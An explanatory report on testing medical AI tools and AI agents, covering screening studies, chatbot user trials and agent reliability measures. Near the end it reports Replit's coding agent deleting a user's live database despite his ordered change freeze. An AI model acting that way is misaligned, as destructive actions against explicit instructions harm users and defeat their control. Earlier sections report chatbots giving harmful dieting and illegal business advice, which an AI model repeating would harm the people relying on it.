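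Google's results may not apply to other products. In the studies Tran and colleagues reviewed, the share of ungradable images ranged from 3% to 24%, and one German practice reported 36% for the AI and 16% for an ophthalmologist. *Effectiveness of AI-Based Tools in Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review from November 2025, found generally robust performance in poorer countries, but most of the studies there were small, short and specific to one site. *Artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy in low-income and middle-income countries* (2023) notes that Google funded its own studies in Thailand and India, and that most of their authors worked or consulted for the company. Google did publish the bad results from the Thai clinics as well as the good ones, but a buyer should still want independent tests.

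### Different products, cameras and clinics

Independent tests have found large differences between products given the same images. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026) describes a comparison of seven systems on 311,604 images from US veterans, in which sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%.

*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) compared three commercial systems on eye photographs from 250 people in northern India. The study used a low-cost camera and kept ungradable images in the test. Sensitivity ranged from 60% to 80% in the study's summary, and specificity from 14% to 96%. One system found disease in 89% of eyes, while human graders found it in 27%. A fourth system, which US regulators had approved, left the study after an interim check found low specificity.

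The researchers installed the best of the three at a community health centre, where it had the opposite problem to Google's system and rejected too few images. Human graders judged 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, 21 of them with cataracts, but the system rejected only four of those 50 and gave results for the other 46. A low refusal rate is good only if the system can detect bad images.

The pilot also had help that a typical clinic might lack. The researchers had set up a darkroom and trained the photographers for 15 days, and the company had spent four months adapting its software. Still, in the first month the system and the experts agreed on image quality no better than chance (a kappa of 0). Kappa had reached 0.74 by the fifth month, which the researchers attribute to the photographer's growing skill. A clinic with high staff turnover might often have new photographers, and so might see agreement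 closer to the first month's.

Tran and colleagues found one study in which the share of gradable images differed between camera models and four in which it didn't, so a buyer can't tell from this evidence whether a new camera will cause trouble. Thresholds may also need local adjustment, as they did with Epic's sepsis model. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* reports that, during a study at 12 London breast-screening sites, researchers monitored how many women the AI would recall and adjusted its threshold accordingly.

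### Constructed patients: Watson for Oncology

Invented cases are the cleanest data, because whoever writes them can leave out anything that doesn't fit. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, is a well-known example. In 2018 the health news outlet STAT reported that, according to internal IBM documents, engineers and doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer centre, had trained the system on a small number of hypothetical patients instead of real ones. The documents also described unsafe and incorrect recommendations.

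A doctor writing a hypothetical case normally includes the facts that decide the treatment, but a real patient may have an illegible scan report, two other diseases and no record of an earlier treatment. Watson also had problems beyond its training data, and Popular Science's *This AI is no doctor* describes IBM's wider Watson health project as neither practical nor flexible enough at scale. Invented cases are still useful for checking rare dangers, such as a drug that would kill a patient with a particular allergy, as long as nobody treats the score on them as a forecast of how the system will perform with real patients.

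### How to run the test

*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful example to follow. The researchers ran eight commercial systems on images from every consecutive screening visit with images in north-east London over two years, a total of 202,886 visits. None of the developers had used these images in training or could see the human grades. If a system couldn't assess an image or failed for a technical reason, the researchers counted the result as positive, because a person would then have to look at the image.

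Sensitivity for disease that needed referral ranged from 84% to 99% across the tested systems. Among people with no visible retinopathy, the false positive rate ranged from 4% to 61%, and one system's rate differed by 44 percentage points between groups of patients. The developers of 17 other systems, including Google's, were invited but did not take part, so the range across the whole market could be wider. London's staff widen every patient's pupils, so a clinic that doesn't would probably get more ungradable images.

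A buyer can do the same on a smaller scale. At each site where the system will run, ordinary staff should use their usual equipment on consecutive patients, and nobody should remove cases afterwards. The list of cases should come from the patients due for screening, because a list of photographs omits anyone staff couldn't photograph. Staff should record a result for every patient, even if it is "no photograph", "system refused" or "connection failed". They should record refusals in a separate column, because a system that refused everybody would have perfect sensitivity under the London rule.

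In this invented example, three clinics each test 100 patients:

| Clinic | Camera | No photograph | System refused | System answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | New | 2 | 6 | 92 |
| B | New | 3 | 9 | 88 |
| C | Old | 4 | 38 | 58 |

Overall, 62 of the 300 patients (21%) got no answer, but at clinic C the figure was 42%. The cause could be the old camera, the lighting or the staff. The table doesn't show which, because only clinic C has an old camera. Lending the clinic a new camera for a week would help show whether the old one is the cause.

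A hundred patients per clinic is enough to show a difference this large, and counting refusals is easy because no expert has to decide the right answer. Measuring sensitivity at each clinic is much harder because, as with sepsis, few patients have the disease. In the Indian sample, 3.7% of the gradable images showed severe or proliferative retinopathy. The buyer will probably have to combine data from the clinics to estimate sensitivity, and should estimate it both for all patients and for only those who got an answer. The estimate for all patients should reflect what the clinics will do after a refusal.

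## Testing with ordinary users: medical chatbots

The quality of a chatbot's input depends on the user. A nurse photographing an eye knows that the grader needs to see the whole retina, but someone with a terrible headache may not know that it matters whether the pain came on suddenly. Most tests of medical chatbots avoid this problem because a researcher writes the questions.

*CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of the advice that chatbots give patients, cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a health professional. A correct list of possible diseases does little to help them if they then make the wrong decision about seeking care.

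### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots improve such decisions. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). They revised each one until they agreed on the best of five actions: self-care, a routine doctor's appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions a patient in each scenario should consider.

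The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios, then chose one of the five actions and named the medical conditions behind the choice. The scenarios included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what to tell the chatbot.

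The researchers also gave the models the full text of each scenario and asked them the same questions directly.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, so if 34.5% of chatbot users named one, about 48% of the control group did. The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of action. Across all four groups, 43% of choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing. People tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

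Even so, participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend AI models to friends or family for medical purposes.

The trial's best-known result, the fall from 95% to under 35%, may overstate how much accuracy was lost when people used the models. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so longer answers were more likely to be counted as correct. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. If the models named more when they worked alone, part of the gap comes from the scoring. The choice of action doesn't have this problem, because everyone had to pick exactly one. The drop there was smaller, and for Llama 3 it could have been due to chance. But the models alone chose the wrong action more than 40% of the time, so many people would have received bad advice even if they and the models had communicated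 perfectly.

### Where the correct answers were lost

The researchers searched every conversation for the conditions that the chatbot had mentioned, which shows how much was lost at each step.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, in conversation with a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
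| Person's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

On average, the rate fell by about 26 percentage points from the first row to the second, and by at least 34 more from the second to the third. So more than half of the drop came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. At most about half of the people who received a correct suggestion included one in their answer.

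Users had little help in choosing among the conditions the chatbots suggested. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions users gave in their answers, 38.7% were correct, barely better than picking at random from the chatbots' suggestions.

To find out what went wrong earlier, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, and the other nine never did. One person whose scenario described gallstones told Command R+ about a pain without saying where it was, how bad or how often it came.

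The models made mistakes too. In two cases, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more details. In two others, it based its answer on a single term that had little to do with the problem, once "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a model recommended calling a partial US phone number and also the Australian emergency line, although everyone in the trial lived in the UK.

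Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be. Two seem to have trusted the chatbot as they would a person, one of them because it "seemed pretty confident". But when Llama 3 misread the symptoms of a kidney stone, the user corrected it and reached the right conclusion.

In the most alarming example, two people using GPT-4o described the subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar messages, both mentioning a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised the first to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the second to seek emergency care. The researchers present this as inconsistency, but only the second user said that the headache had come on suddenly, which is a classic sign of this kind of bleeding. That difference helps explain the model's behaviour, but its advice to the first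 user was still unacceptable, because the symptoms also fit meningitis, which was on the doctors' list for this scenario, and a doctor would have asked how the headache began.

### Why exams and simulated patients gave no warning

Developers often cite a medical chatbot's licensing exam scores as evidence in its favor. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions from MedQA, a standard set of licensing exam questions, choosing ones that mentioned the conditions in their scenarios. For each model and scenario, they compared the model's exam score with how well people had done using it.

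The exam score was higher than the users' score in all 30 comparisons for naming conditions and in 26 of 30 for choosing an action. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. The two sets of scores were largely unrelated, so a buyer couldn't use the exam to predict which scenarios would cause trouble. Some of that may be noise, because a few conditions had very few questions (tinnitus had six).

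An exam question supplies the relevant facts in medical language and usually a list of possible answers, so someone has already turned a person's complaint into a case. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this missing stage the "preformulation gap". Doctors close it by taking a history. In a classic study the paper cites, doctors had already reached the eventual diagnosis in 66 of 80 new cases after reading the referral letter and talking to the patient.

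The Oxford researchers also tested the three models with simulated patients, which should be a better test because they at least hold a conversation. They instructed GPT-4o to play the patient and had it consult each model ten times per scenario. The simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the human results.

The simulated patients were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patient chose the right action in all ten runs or in none. Ten runs with one simulated patient are therefore closer to one trial than to ten. Real people given the same scenario differ in what they notice, what they think is worth typing, and how they interpret the reply.

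Testers could have adjusted for the simulator's high scores if it had ranked the scenarios correctly, but it mostly didn't. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another at choosing an action, real people scored only about 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between simulated and real scores.

*SIM-UT* (2026) describes a better simulator for testing triage chatbots, which advise people how urgently they need care. Three organisations that run health services in South Africa, Kenya and India helped to base its simulated users on the people they serve. That should produce more realistic messages than telling a model to play a patient without medical knowledge. To decide how far to trust any simulator, a buyer should ask for the comparison Bean and colleagues made between simulated and real users' scores on the same tasks.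 Until a simulator has passed that test, it is most useful for finding obvious faults cheaply before testing with people.

### Objections to the trial

The most common objection is that the models are old. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and current models have far more medical knowledge. But lack of knowledge was a small part of the problem, at least for naming conditions, where the models alone already succeeded in 95% of cases. Models would help users most by asking for missing facts and making the important suggestion stand out. Newer models may well do both better, but measuring how much better requires a trial with people.

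Tests from 2026 with written cases suggest that missing information still causes errors. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) gave six recent models 60 published cases, rewritten in the style of a patient's message. The models judged the urgency correctly 79% of the time when they could answer in their own words. They did worse when a message contained only symptoms than when it also included objective data. GPT-5.3 Instant's accuracy, for example, fell from 82.5% with objective data to 65.8% without it. With objective data, the models were more than twice as likely to overstate the urgency as to understate it, but with symptoms alone, they understated it slightly more often.

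The same paper gives reason for caution about any single figure for a chatbot's triage errors. On a small group of emergency cases, the models understated the urgency between 17% and 50% of the time, depending on how the researchers worded the case and which answer format they required. *CARE-Bench* cites an evaluation in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, understated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overstated it in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. These rates are worrying, but they come from one format, and no patient typed the messages.

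A second objection is that the participants were acting. They earned £2.25, felt no pain and had nothing to lose by skimming the reply, so real patients might read more carefully. Participants also had a clear description of their symptoms written by doctors, which no real patient has, but a real patient can answer questions that the scenario doesn't cover, such as whether the pain gets worse after eating. Nobody knows which effect is larger. The scenarios also described common conditions that many people can recognise or look up, and chatbots might be more helpful with rare ones.

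Critics also point out that the control group could search the web. This is a strength of the design for deciding whether to offer people a chatbot, because without one they would search the web. But it limits the conclusion to places with similar alternatives. People in Britain can consult the free NHS website, and a chatbot might help more where nothing comparable exists in the local language.

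During the trial, a fault left 98 participants without a reply from their chatbot, and the researchers replaced those participants. That was reasonable in a study of how people and models communicate. But a product test that copies the method should count such cases as failures, for the same reason that an eye-screening trial should count the photographs its system rejects.

### Google's study with real patients

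Google has tested a more active chatbot, AMIE, which runs on its Gemini models and interviews the patient. It asks for information that is still missing, then summarises the patient's answers and invites corrections before suggesting possible diagnoses. This directly addresses the first kind of loss in the Oxford trial, where users left out facts and the model didn't ask for them.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports how AMIE performed at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. Patients with an urgent appointment chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand, and their doctor received the transcript and a summary. The Lancet published the study in October 2026, as Schaekermann (2026) announced in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*.

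Of 114 patients who started a chat, 100 finished it and 98 also attended their appointment. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final one, or something very close to it, in 88 of the 98 cases (90%), and its first suggestion was right in 55 (56%). Doctors rated the diagnoses and treatment plans without knowing their source. They found AMIE's about as good overall as those of the clinic's doctors, but less practical and less cost-effective.

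These results from real patients are encouraging and suggest that a chatbot can take a good medical history if its developers design it to. How much more we can conclude from them depends on who took part, who was watching and what the researchers could compare.

The study's 98 patients represent about 7% of the clinic's 1,452 urgent appointments during that period. Patients needed a single complaint, English as a primary language, an account on the clinic's website and a computer, because the supervision didn't work on a phone. The researchers excluded pregnant women and people with mental health complaints. Clinic staff had already ruled out anyone who needed emergency care, so the study couldn't test whether AMIE would send someone to hospital in time. More than half of the clinic's urgent visits were by people over 60, but at least half of the participants were under 50. As a result of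 this selection, the study included few of the people whom the Oxford trial suggests would struggle most.

A doctor watched every chat live through screen sharing, ready to stop it if the patient was at risk or in distress. The doctors did not have to stop any of the 100 chats, but by the rule of three, the true rate of stops for similar patients could plausibly be as high as about 3%. The researchers switched to a smaller, faster Gemini model after 50 chats because replies were slow, so the upper limit for either version alone is about 6%.

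The supervising doctors didn't stop any chats, but they did help. In three chats the supervisor made a remark, once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), doctors corrected or added to up to six chats. Supervisors also helped many patients set up the software. After each chat, the supervisor talked to the patient and cleared up any errors before the patient filled in the satisfaction survey, so the high ratings partly reflect the supervisor's help.

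Every patient used AMIE, so nobody can tell whether their visits went better than they would have without it. Doctors returned surveys for only 60 visits, about 60% of the total, and in 16 of those they hadn't had a chance to read the transcript. In 33 of the other 44, they called the transcript helpful for preparing.

The 90% figure also has a weakness similar to label leakage. The final diagnosis came from the patient's records eight weeks later, and the doctor who made the first entries had usually received AMIE's list of suggestions. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the diagnosis. If AMIE's list influenced some of those doctors, AMIE was partly scored against its own suggestions. The reviewers who settled the final diagnosis didn't see AMIE's output, but the records they used could already reflect it. Accuracy was still high in the 46 cases that a test confirmed, so this effect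 probably isn't large. The comparison between AMIE and the doctors is hard to interpret in either direction, because the doctors could examine the patient and read both the medical record and AMIE's transcript.

For anyone planning to offer a chatbot to the public, the study's most important limitation is that it did not test the step where performance fell the most in the Oxford trial. AMIE's patients had already decided to see a doctor, and the doctor made the decisions afterwards. A hospital could reasonably use these results to plan a larger trial of using AMIE to interview patients before appointments, but they only weakly support letting people at home rely on it to decide whether they need an appointment.

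Earlier tests of AMIE used actors trained to play patients. In this study, real patients tended to rate its conversation lower than the actors had, particularly on trust, and fewer than half thought it would keep their information confidential. Actors are a better substitute for patients than a language model is, but they aren't sharing their own private medical information.

### Microsoft's simulated cases

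In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in Science of MAI-DxO, a system in which several simulated AI doctors debate a case and choose which questions to ask and tests to order. According to Park (2026), on the Korean news site iNews24, the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Physicians working without references correctly diagnosed 22%, and those who could use textbooks and the internet 36%. On cases from US emergency departments, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

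This is a much harder test than an exam because the system has to work out what to ask. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes a language model called the Gatekeeper that holds the case file and reveals facts when the AI or the physician requests them. The results are strong evidence that the system can reason through a difficult case step by step, and its advantage over physicians is too large to be due to luck.

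But the Gatekeeper has the whole file, while a patient may be embarrassed, forget a medicine or insist that the problem is only stress. In the Oxford trial, replacing the human participants with a language model raised the rate of naming a relevant condition from under 35% to 61%. That difference can't be applied to MAI-DxO, a far stronger system that Microsoft presents as a tool for clinicians, but it does mean that a score of 83% with the Gatekeeper can't be used to predict performance with a patient.

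The comparison with physicians also has limits. Park cites the technology site TechCrunch's observation that the physicians were generalists, whereas hospitals would normally give such cases to specialists or a team. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients. Microsoft is addressing this with a study of real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the Boston hospital whose clinic tested AMIE. Finding out whether clinicians make better decisions with such a tool will require separate trials.

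### Tessa, a chatbot that changed after its trial

Even a good trial with real users can stop being relevant. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, withdrew Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders. NPR reported in June of that year that Tessa had given users dieting advice, such as counting calories and weighing themselves weekly, which can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder.

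Tessa had better evidence behind it than most health chatbots. In a randomised trial with about 700 women, it reduced their concerns about weight and body shape. But the version in the trial could only give replies that people had written in advance. The company that ran the software later added generative AI, and the charity said it hadn't known about the change. An activist discovered the harmful advice by asking Tessa ordinary questions about what it could do for her, which anyone at the charity could have done in an afternoon.

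A buyer can guard against this by requiring the vendor to announce every change to the model or its instructions, and keeping a set of real users' questions to rerun after each change. These steps may be enough for a small change, but Tessa's switch from prewritten to generated replies made it a different product, which needed a new trial.

### How to run a user test

The test should begin with healthy people using the chatbot in made-up scenarios, since it would be wrong to let sick people rely on it first. If the results are good, patients can then use it under a doctor's supervision.

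Participants should come from the public the chatbot is for. A test of a service for a whole city should include older people, people who read slowly or speak another first language, and people who will use a phone. An online panel is convenient but leaves out those who are least comfortable with computers, so the team may have to recruit some participants in waiting rooms or libraries. Nobody who works for the vendor or on the project should be a participant.

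The team should give each participant a goal, such as "Decide what you would do about this tonight", but no advice about what to type. People tend to copy phrases from a written scenario, so a short film of someone describing the problem would force them to use their own words.

Real users are often hurried, vague or mistaken about their condition, and the test should deliberately include all three. Some participants could have a three-minute limit. Some scenarios could mention the main symptom only in passing, and others could include a mistaken belief, such as that chest pain comes from lifting boxes. The team should decide beforehand how many participants get each version, so that it can report the results for each version separately.

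A trial should randomly assign half of the participants to the chatbot and half to whatever they would normally use. In 2026, that will often be a general-purpose chatbot, and the control group should be free to use one. A hospital that pays for a specialized product needs to know whether it works better than what patients can already use for free.

The main score is whether the participant's final decision matches the one doctors agreed on in advance. The team should count decisions that were too cautious separately from those that were not cautious enough, because an unnecessary visit and a missed emergency have very different consequences. Itemised scoring of the chatbot's replies also helps show why a decision was wrong, and reading 30 transcripts, as Bean and colleagues did, takes a day or two.

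In an invented example, each group has 400 participants:

| Final decision | Chatbot | Usual sources |
|---|---|---|
| Right level of care | 212 | 172 |
| Not cautious enough | 96 | 140 |
| Too cautious | 68 | 80 |
| Gave up or got no reply | 24 | 8 |

The chatbot group made the right decision 53% of the time and the other group 43%, a difference of 10 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 3 to 17. Leaving out the people who gave up would change the figures to 56% and 44% and overstate the benefit. Groups of this size are about the minimum needed to detect a 10-point difference, because with 390 people in each, a true difference that large has an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant result. If only a difference of 20 points would justify buying the chatbot, about 95 people per group are enough.

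A chatbot that does better than a search engine on average can still do worse for some users. Suppose its whole advantage comes from participants who had plenty of time, while those with three minutes underestimated emergencies more often than people using a search engine. The hospital should then delay the release, have the vendor change how the chatbot opens the conversation, perhaps by asking about danger signs first, and test the new version on people who haven't used the old one.

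## Testing the full range of tasks, repeatedly

A medical chatbot mostly does one kind of job, but an agent that can use software tools may have to do dozens. An airline's customer-service agent, for example, looks up bookings, changes flights, pays some refunds and refuses others. A pilot that covers only a few kinds of task, or tries each task only once, can make such an agent look more reliable than it is.

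The first problem is case mix. If an agent succeeds at 95% of booking look-ups and 60% of refunds, a pilot made up only of look-ups will show a 95% success rate, which is correct for look-ups but gives no indication of how often refunds fail.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers use two measures for repeated attempts at the same task. Pass@*k* is the chance of at least one success in *k* tries, and pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* tries succeed. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

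pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^*k* = *p*ᵏ

| Success rate per try | At least one success in 5 | All 5 succeed | All 20 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 99.8% | 17% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 59% | 12% |
| 99% | practically 100% | 95% | 82% |

A company that records a demo up to five times and publishes the best take is showing pass@5. A service that runs unattended and must handle the same request correctly for five customers needs pass^5. If an agent succeeds on 70% of attempts, the video will almost certainly show a success, but the service will fail at least one of the five customers 83% of the time. Pass@*k* is a fair measure for some uses, such as drafting slogans, where a person can ask again and recognise a good answer.

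The formulas apply to one task at a time, so putting an average success rate into them can give the wrong result. Of the two hypothetical agents that both average 80%, the one that always succeeds on eight tasks and always fails on two has an average pass^5 of 80%, while the one that succeeds 80% of the time on every task has a pass^5 of 33%. A tester has to run each task several times, calculate pass^*k* for each, and average the results.

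### Errors over many steps

Most agent tasks are chains of steps, and the same multiplication applies to those steps. If each of *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *s*, and any error ruins the result, the whole task succeeds with probability *s*ⁿ.

| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 95% |

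A pilot of five-step tasks therefore says little about 50-step ones, even if the individual steps are no harder.

This calculation underestimates reliability when the agent can detect and correct its mistakes. Suppose a check catches 90% of errors, and the agent then gets one retry that is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. A step that succeeds 95% of the time on the first attempt then succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 99.3%. Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing correctly rises from 8% to about 70%.

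Programming agents can often check their work by running the code. In a talk about an automated analysis of 2,184 agent runs, Kirgis (2025) reported that agents were nearly twice as likely to succeed when they could verify a candidate solution. Part of that difference may arise because tasks with checkable answers are easier. Checking also helps less if the retry fails for the same reason as the first attempt, and it can't restore a file once the agent has deleted the only copy.

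### Fifteen models, tested repeatedly

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to repeatedly test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. In the second, τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated airline customer and changes bookings or pays refunds. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors, such as wrong answer keys.

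| Dimension | What it measures | How they tested it | Trend in newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result | Five runs of each task | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Whether performance survives disturbances | Five rewordings of each task, simulated faults in 20% of tool calls, changed data formats | Most models already near the maximum on faults and formats, but very uneven on rewording |
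| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | The agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task | Better on average, but mixed at picking out the failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how harmfully | Another model reads the full record of each run | Far fewer violations, with wrong charges and refunds still the most common |

Predictability has two parts that are easy to confuse, calibration and the ability to tell successes from failures. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one is well calibrated, because its confidence matches its average success rate, but its confidence can't help a person decide which results to check. Calibration clearly improved in newer models. The ability to tell successes from failures generally improved on the airline tasks, but stagnated or got worse on GAIA.

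Under the study's consistency formula, (2*p* − 1)², an agent that approves the same refund in three runs out of five scores only 0.04. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, notes that an earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, a mistake that readers pointed out.

The dashboard pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* show how differently the measures can move between two versions of a product:

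| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Share of accuracy kept after rewording | 87% | 100% |
| Calibration | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| AUROC of the agent's confidence | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Runs without a rule violation | 94.9% | 93.6% |

Accuracy rose by 19 points from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, but consistency hardly changed. The published figures fit three runs of each task, 78 in total, better than the five runs in the study's plan. If there were three, GPT-5.2 solved six of the 26 tasks in some runs but not others, and GPT-5.5 did so on five. GPT-5.2 solved only 12 or 13 tasks all three times, while GPT-5.5 solved 18 or 19. The consistency score barely reflects this improvement because it treats tasks failed every time as just as consistent as tasks solved every time. A buyer should therefore look at pass^*k* as well. The small drop in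 the last row is a difference of one run.

The study's main finding, that reliability has improved much less than accuracy, also depends partly on the scales, because the reliability score had less room to rise. On the dashboard, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The least accurate model scores 0.69 partly because robustness measures the share of accuracy a model keeps under a disturbance, and a model that rarely succeeds has little accuracy to lose.

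The fault test was also mild. In the published test code, the software that creates a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only about one fault in ten (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) remains after all three retries, which is about 2% of all calls. High scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that an agent could cope with a service that stays down for an hour.

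The results come from one agent design per benchmark, and a different design might have changed them. With 26 airline tasks, one task changes the score by almost four points. The models are also no longer the newest. In late November 2026 the dashboard still listed the same 15, and the newest from each company were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

### Newer models on simple questions

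In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested later models, though on questions rather than agent tasks. They gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups, each with four close variants of one problem. Every model answered every question six times.

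The five best models, among them GPT-6.2 Astra and two versions of Gemini 4, were right 96% to 98% of the time on single tries. The strictest score was the chance of getting all 16 tries right, four at each of the four variants. On that score, the same five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Small differences between models on single tries also became large ones. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the strictest score.

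If errors fell at random, a model with a 97% success rate would give 16 correct answers in a row only 61% of the time. The top models did much better because their errors clustered on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed in all six runs, and the other half from questions with mixed results.

Clustered errors are easier to manage, provided a tester finds them, but a model's performance on one variant of a problem is a poor predictor of its performance on another. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the four-variant groups with any failure had failures on just one variant, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. A tester who tried one variant of each problem would miss most of these failures.

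Reliability also depends on how much reasoning a company pays for. Setting GPT-6.2 Astra to low effort lowered its single-try accuracy from 97.8% to 94.9%, but its strict score fell much further, from 92.4% to 74.3%. A company that runs its pilot on a more expensive setting than its service will use should repeat the test on the cheaper setting before launch.

The 86% is not a forecast for everyday work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and the models had no tools. The standard is also severe. People didn't take the repeated test, but they answered 91% of the original questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time.

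### Three deployments that failed in public

In October 2023, New York City opened a chatbot to answer business owners' questions about city rules. The Markup, a news site, reported in March 2024 that the chatbot had told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips and told shops they could refuse cash, both of which are illegal there. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that asking the same question repeatedly would have exposed contradictory answers. But repetition can't expose an error if the chatbot gives the same wrong answer every time. The city's testing seems to have lacked a list of common questions from each area of law, with lawyer-approved answers.

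Replit's coding agent is a clearer case of an untested condition. In July 2025 it deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was building an app with it and had ordered a freeze on changes. His earlier sessions had shown that the agent could write software, but they hadn't tested whether it would obey a freeze while it still had permission to make changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded to the deletion by announcing that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

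By August 2025, Taco Bell had put AI order-taking into more than 500 drive-throughs, and customers were sharing videos of its mistakes, including one in which a man orders 18,000 cups of water. The chain told The Wall Street Journal that it was reconsidering where to use the system, and that people might do better at busy restaurants. The AI had taken about two million orders, so a few videos provide almost no information about its error rate. But they suggest that the company had neither tested enough with customers trying to confuse the system nor set a sensible limit on quantities.

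### How working deployments stay dependable

Limits on quantities and on access to the live database would have prevented two of these failures, whichever model was used. Companies whose agents work seem to rely heavily on such limits. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams with agents in real use and surveyed the developers of 86 deployed systems between April and November 2025. Both groups included some pilots.

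Most teams kept the tasks narrow. In 16 of the 20 interviews, the agent followed a workflow that people had laid out in advance. One agent that handles insurance approvals has some freedom within each step, but it must look up the patient's coverage, then review medical necessity, then identify risks. Of the 60 survey respondents who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the chance of an error-free run is 77% over five steps and 8% over 50.

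Teams also restricted permissions. One agent that investigates software outages could read the company's systems and write a report, but engineers had to make any repairs. Other teams let agents make changes only in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, where automatic checks ran before anything reached the live version. Another team gave its agent the same access as the employee using it. Only one of the 20 teams let an agent explore freely, and that agent was confined to a sandbox.

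The third protection was human review, which 74% of the 31 respondents to that question used to evaluate their agents. Some teams had a second model score its confidence in each output. People then checked the low-scoring outputs and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The random sample is needed to catch wrong outputs that received high scores.

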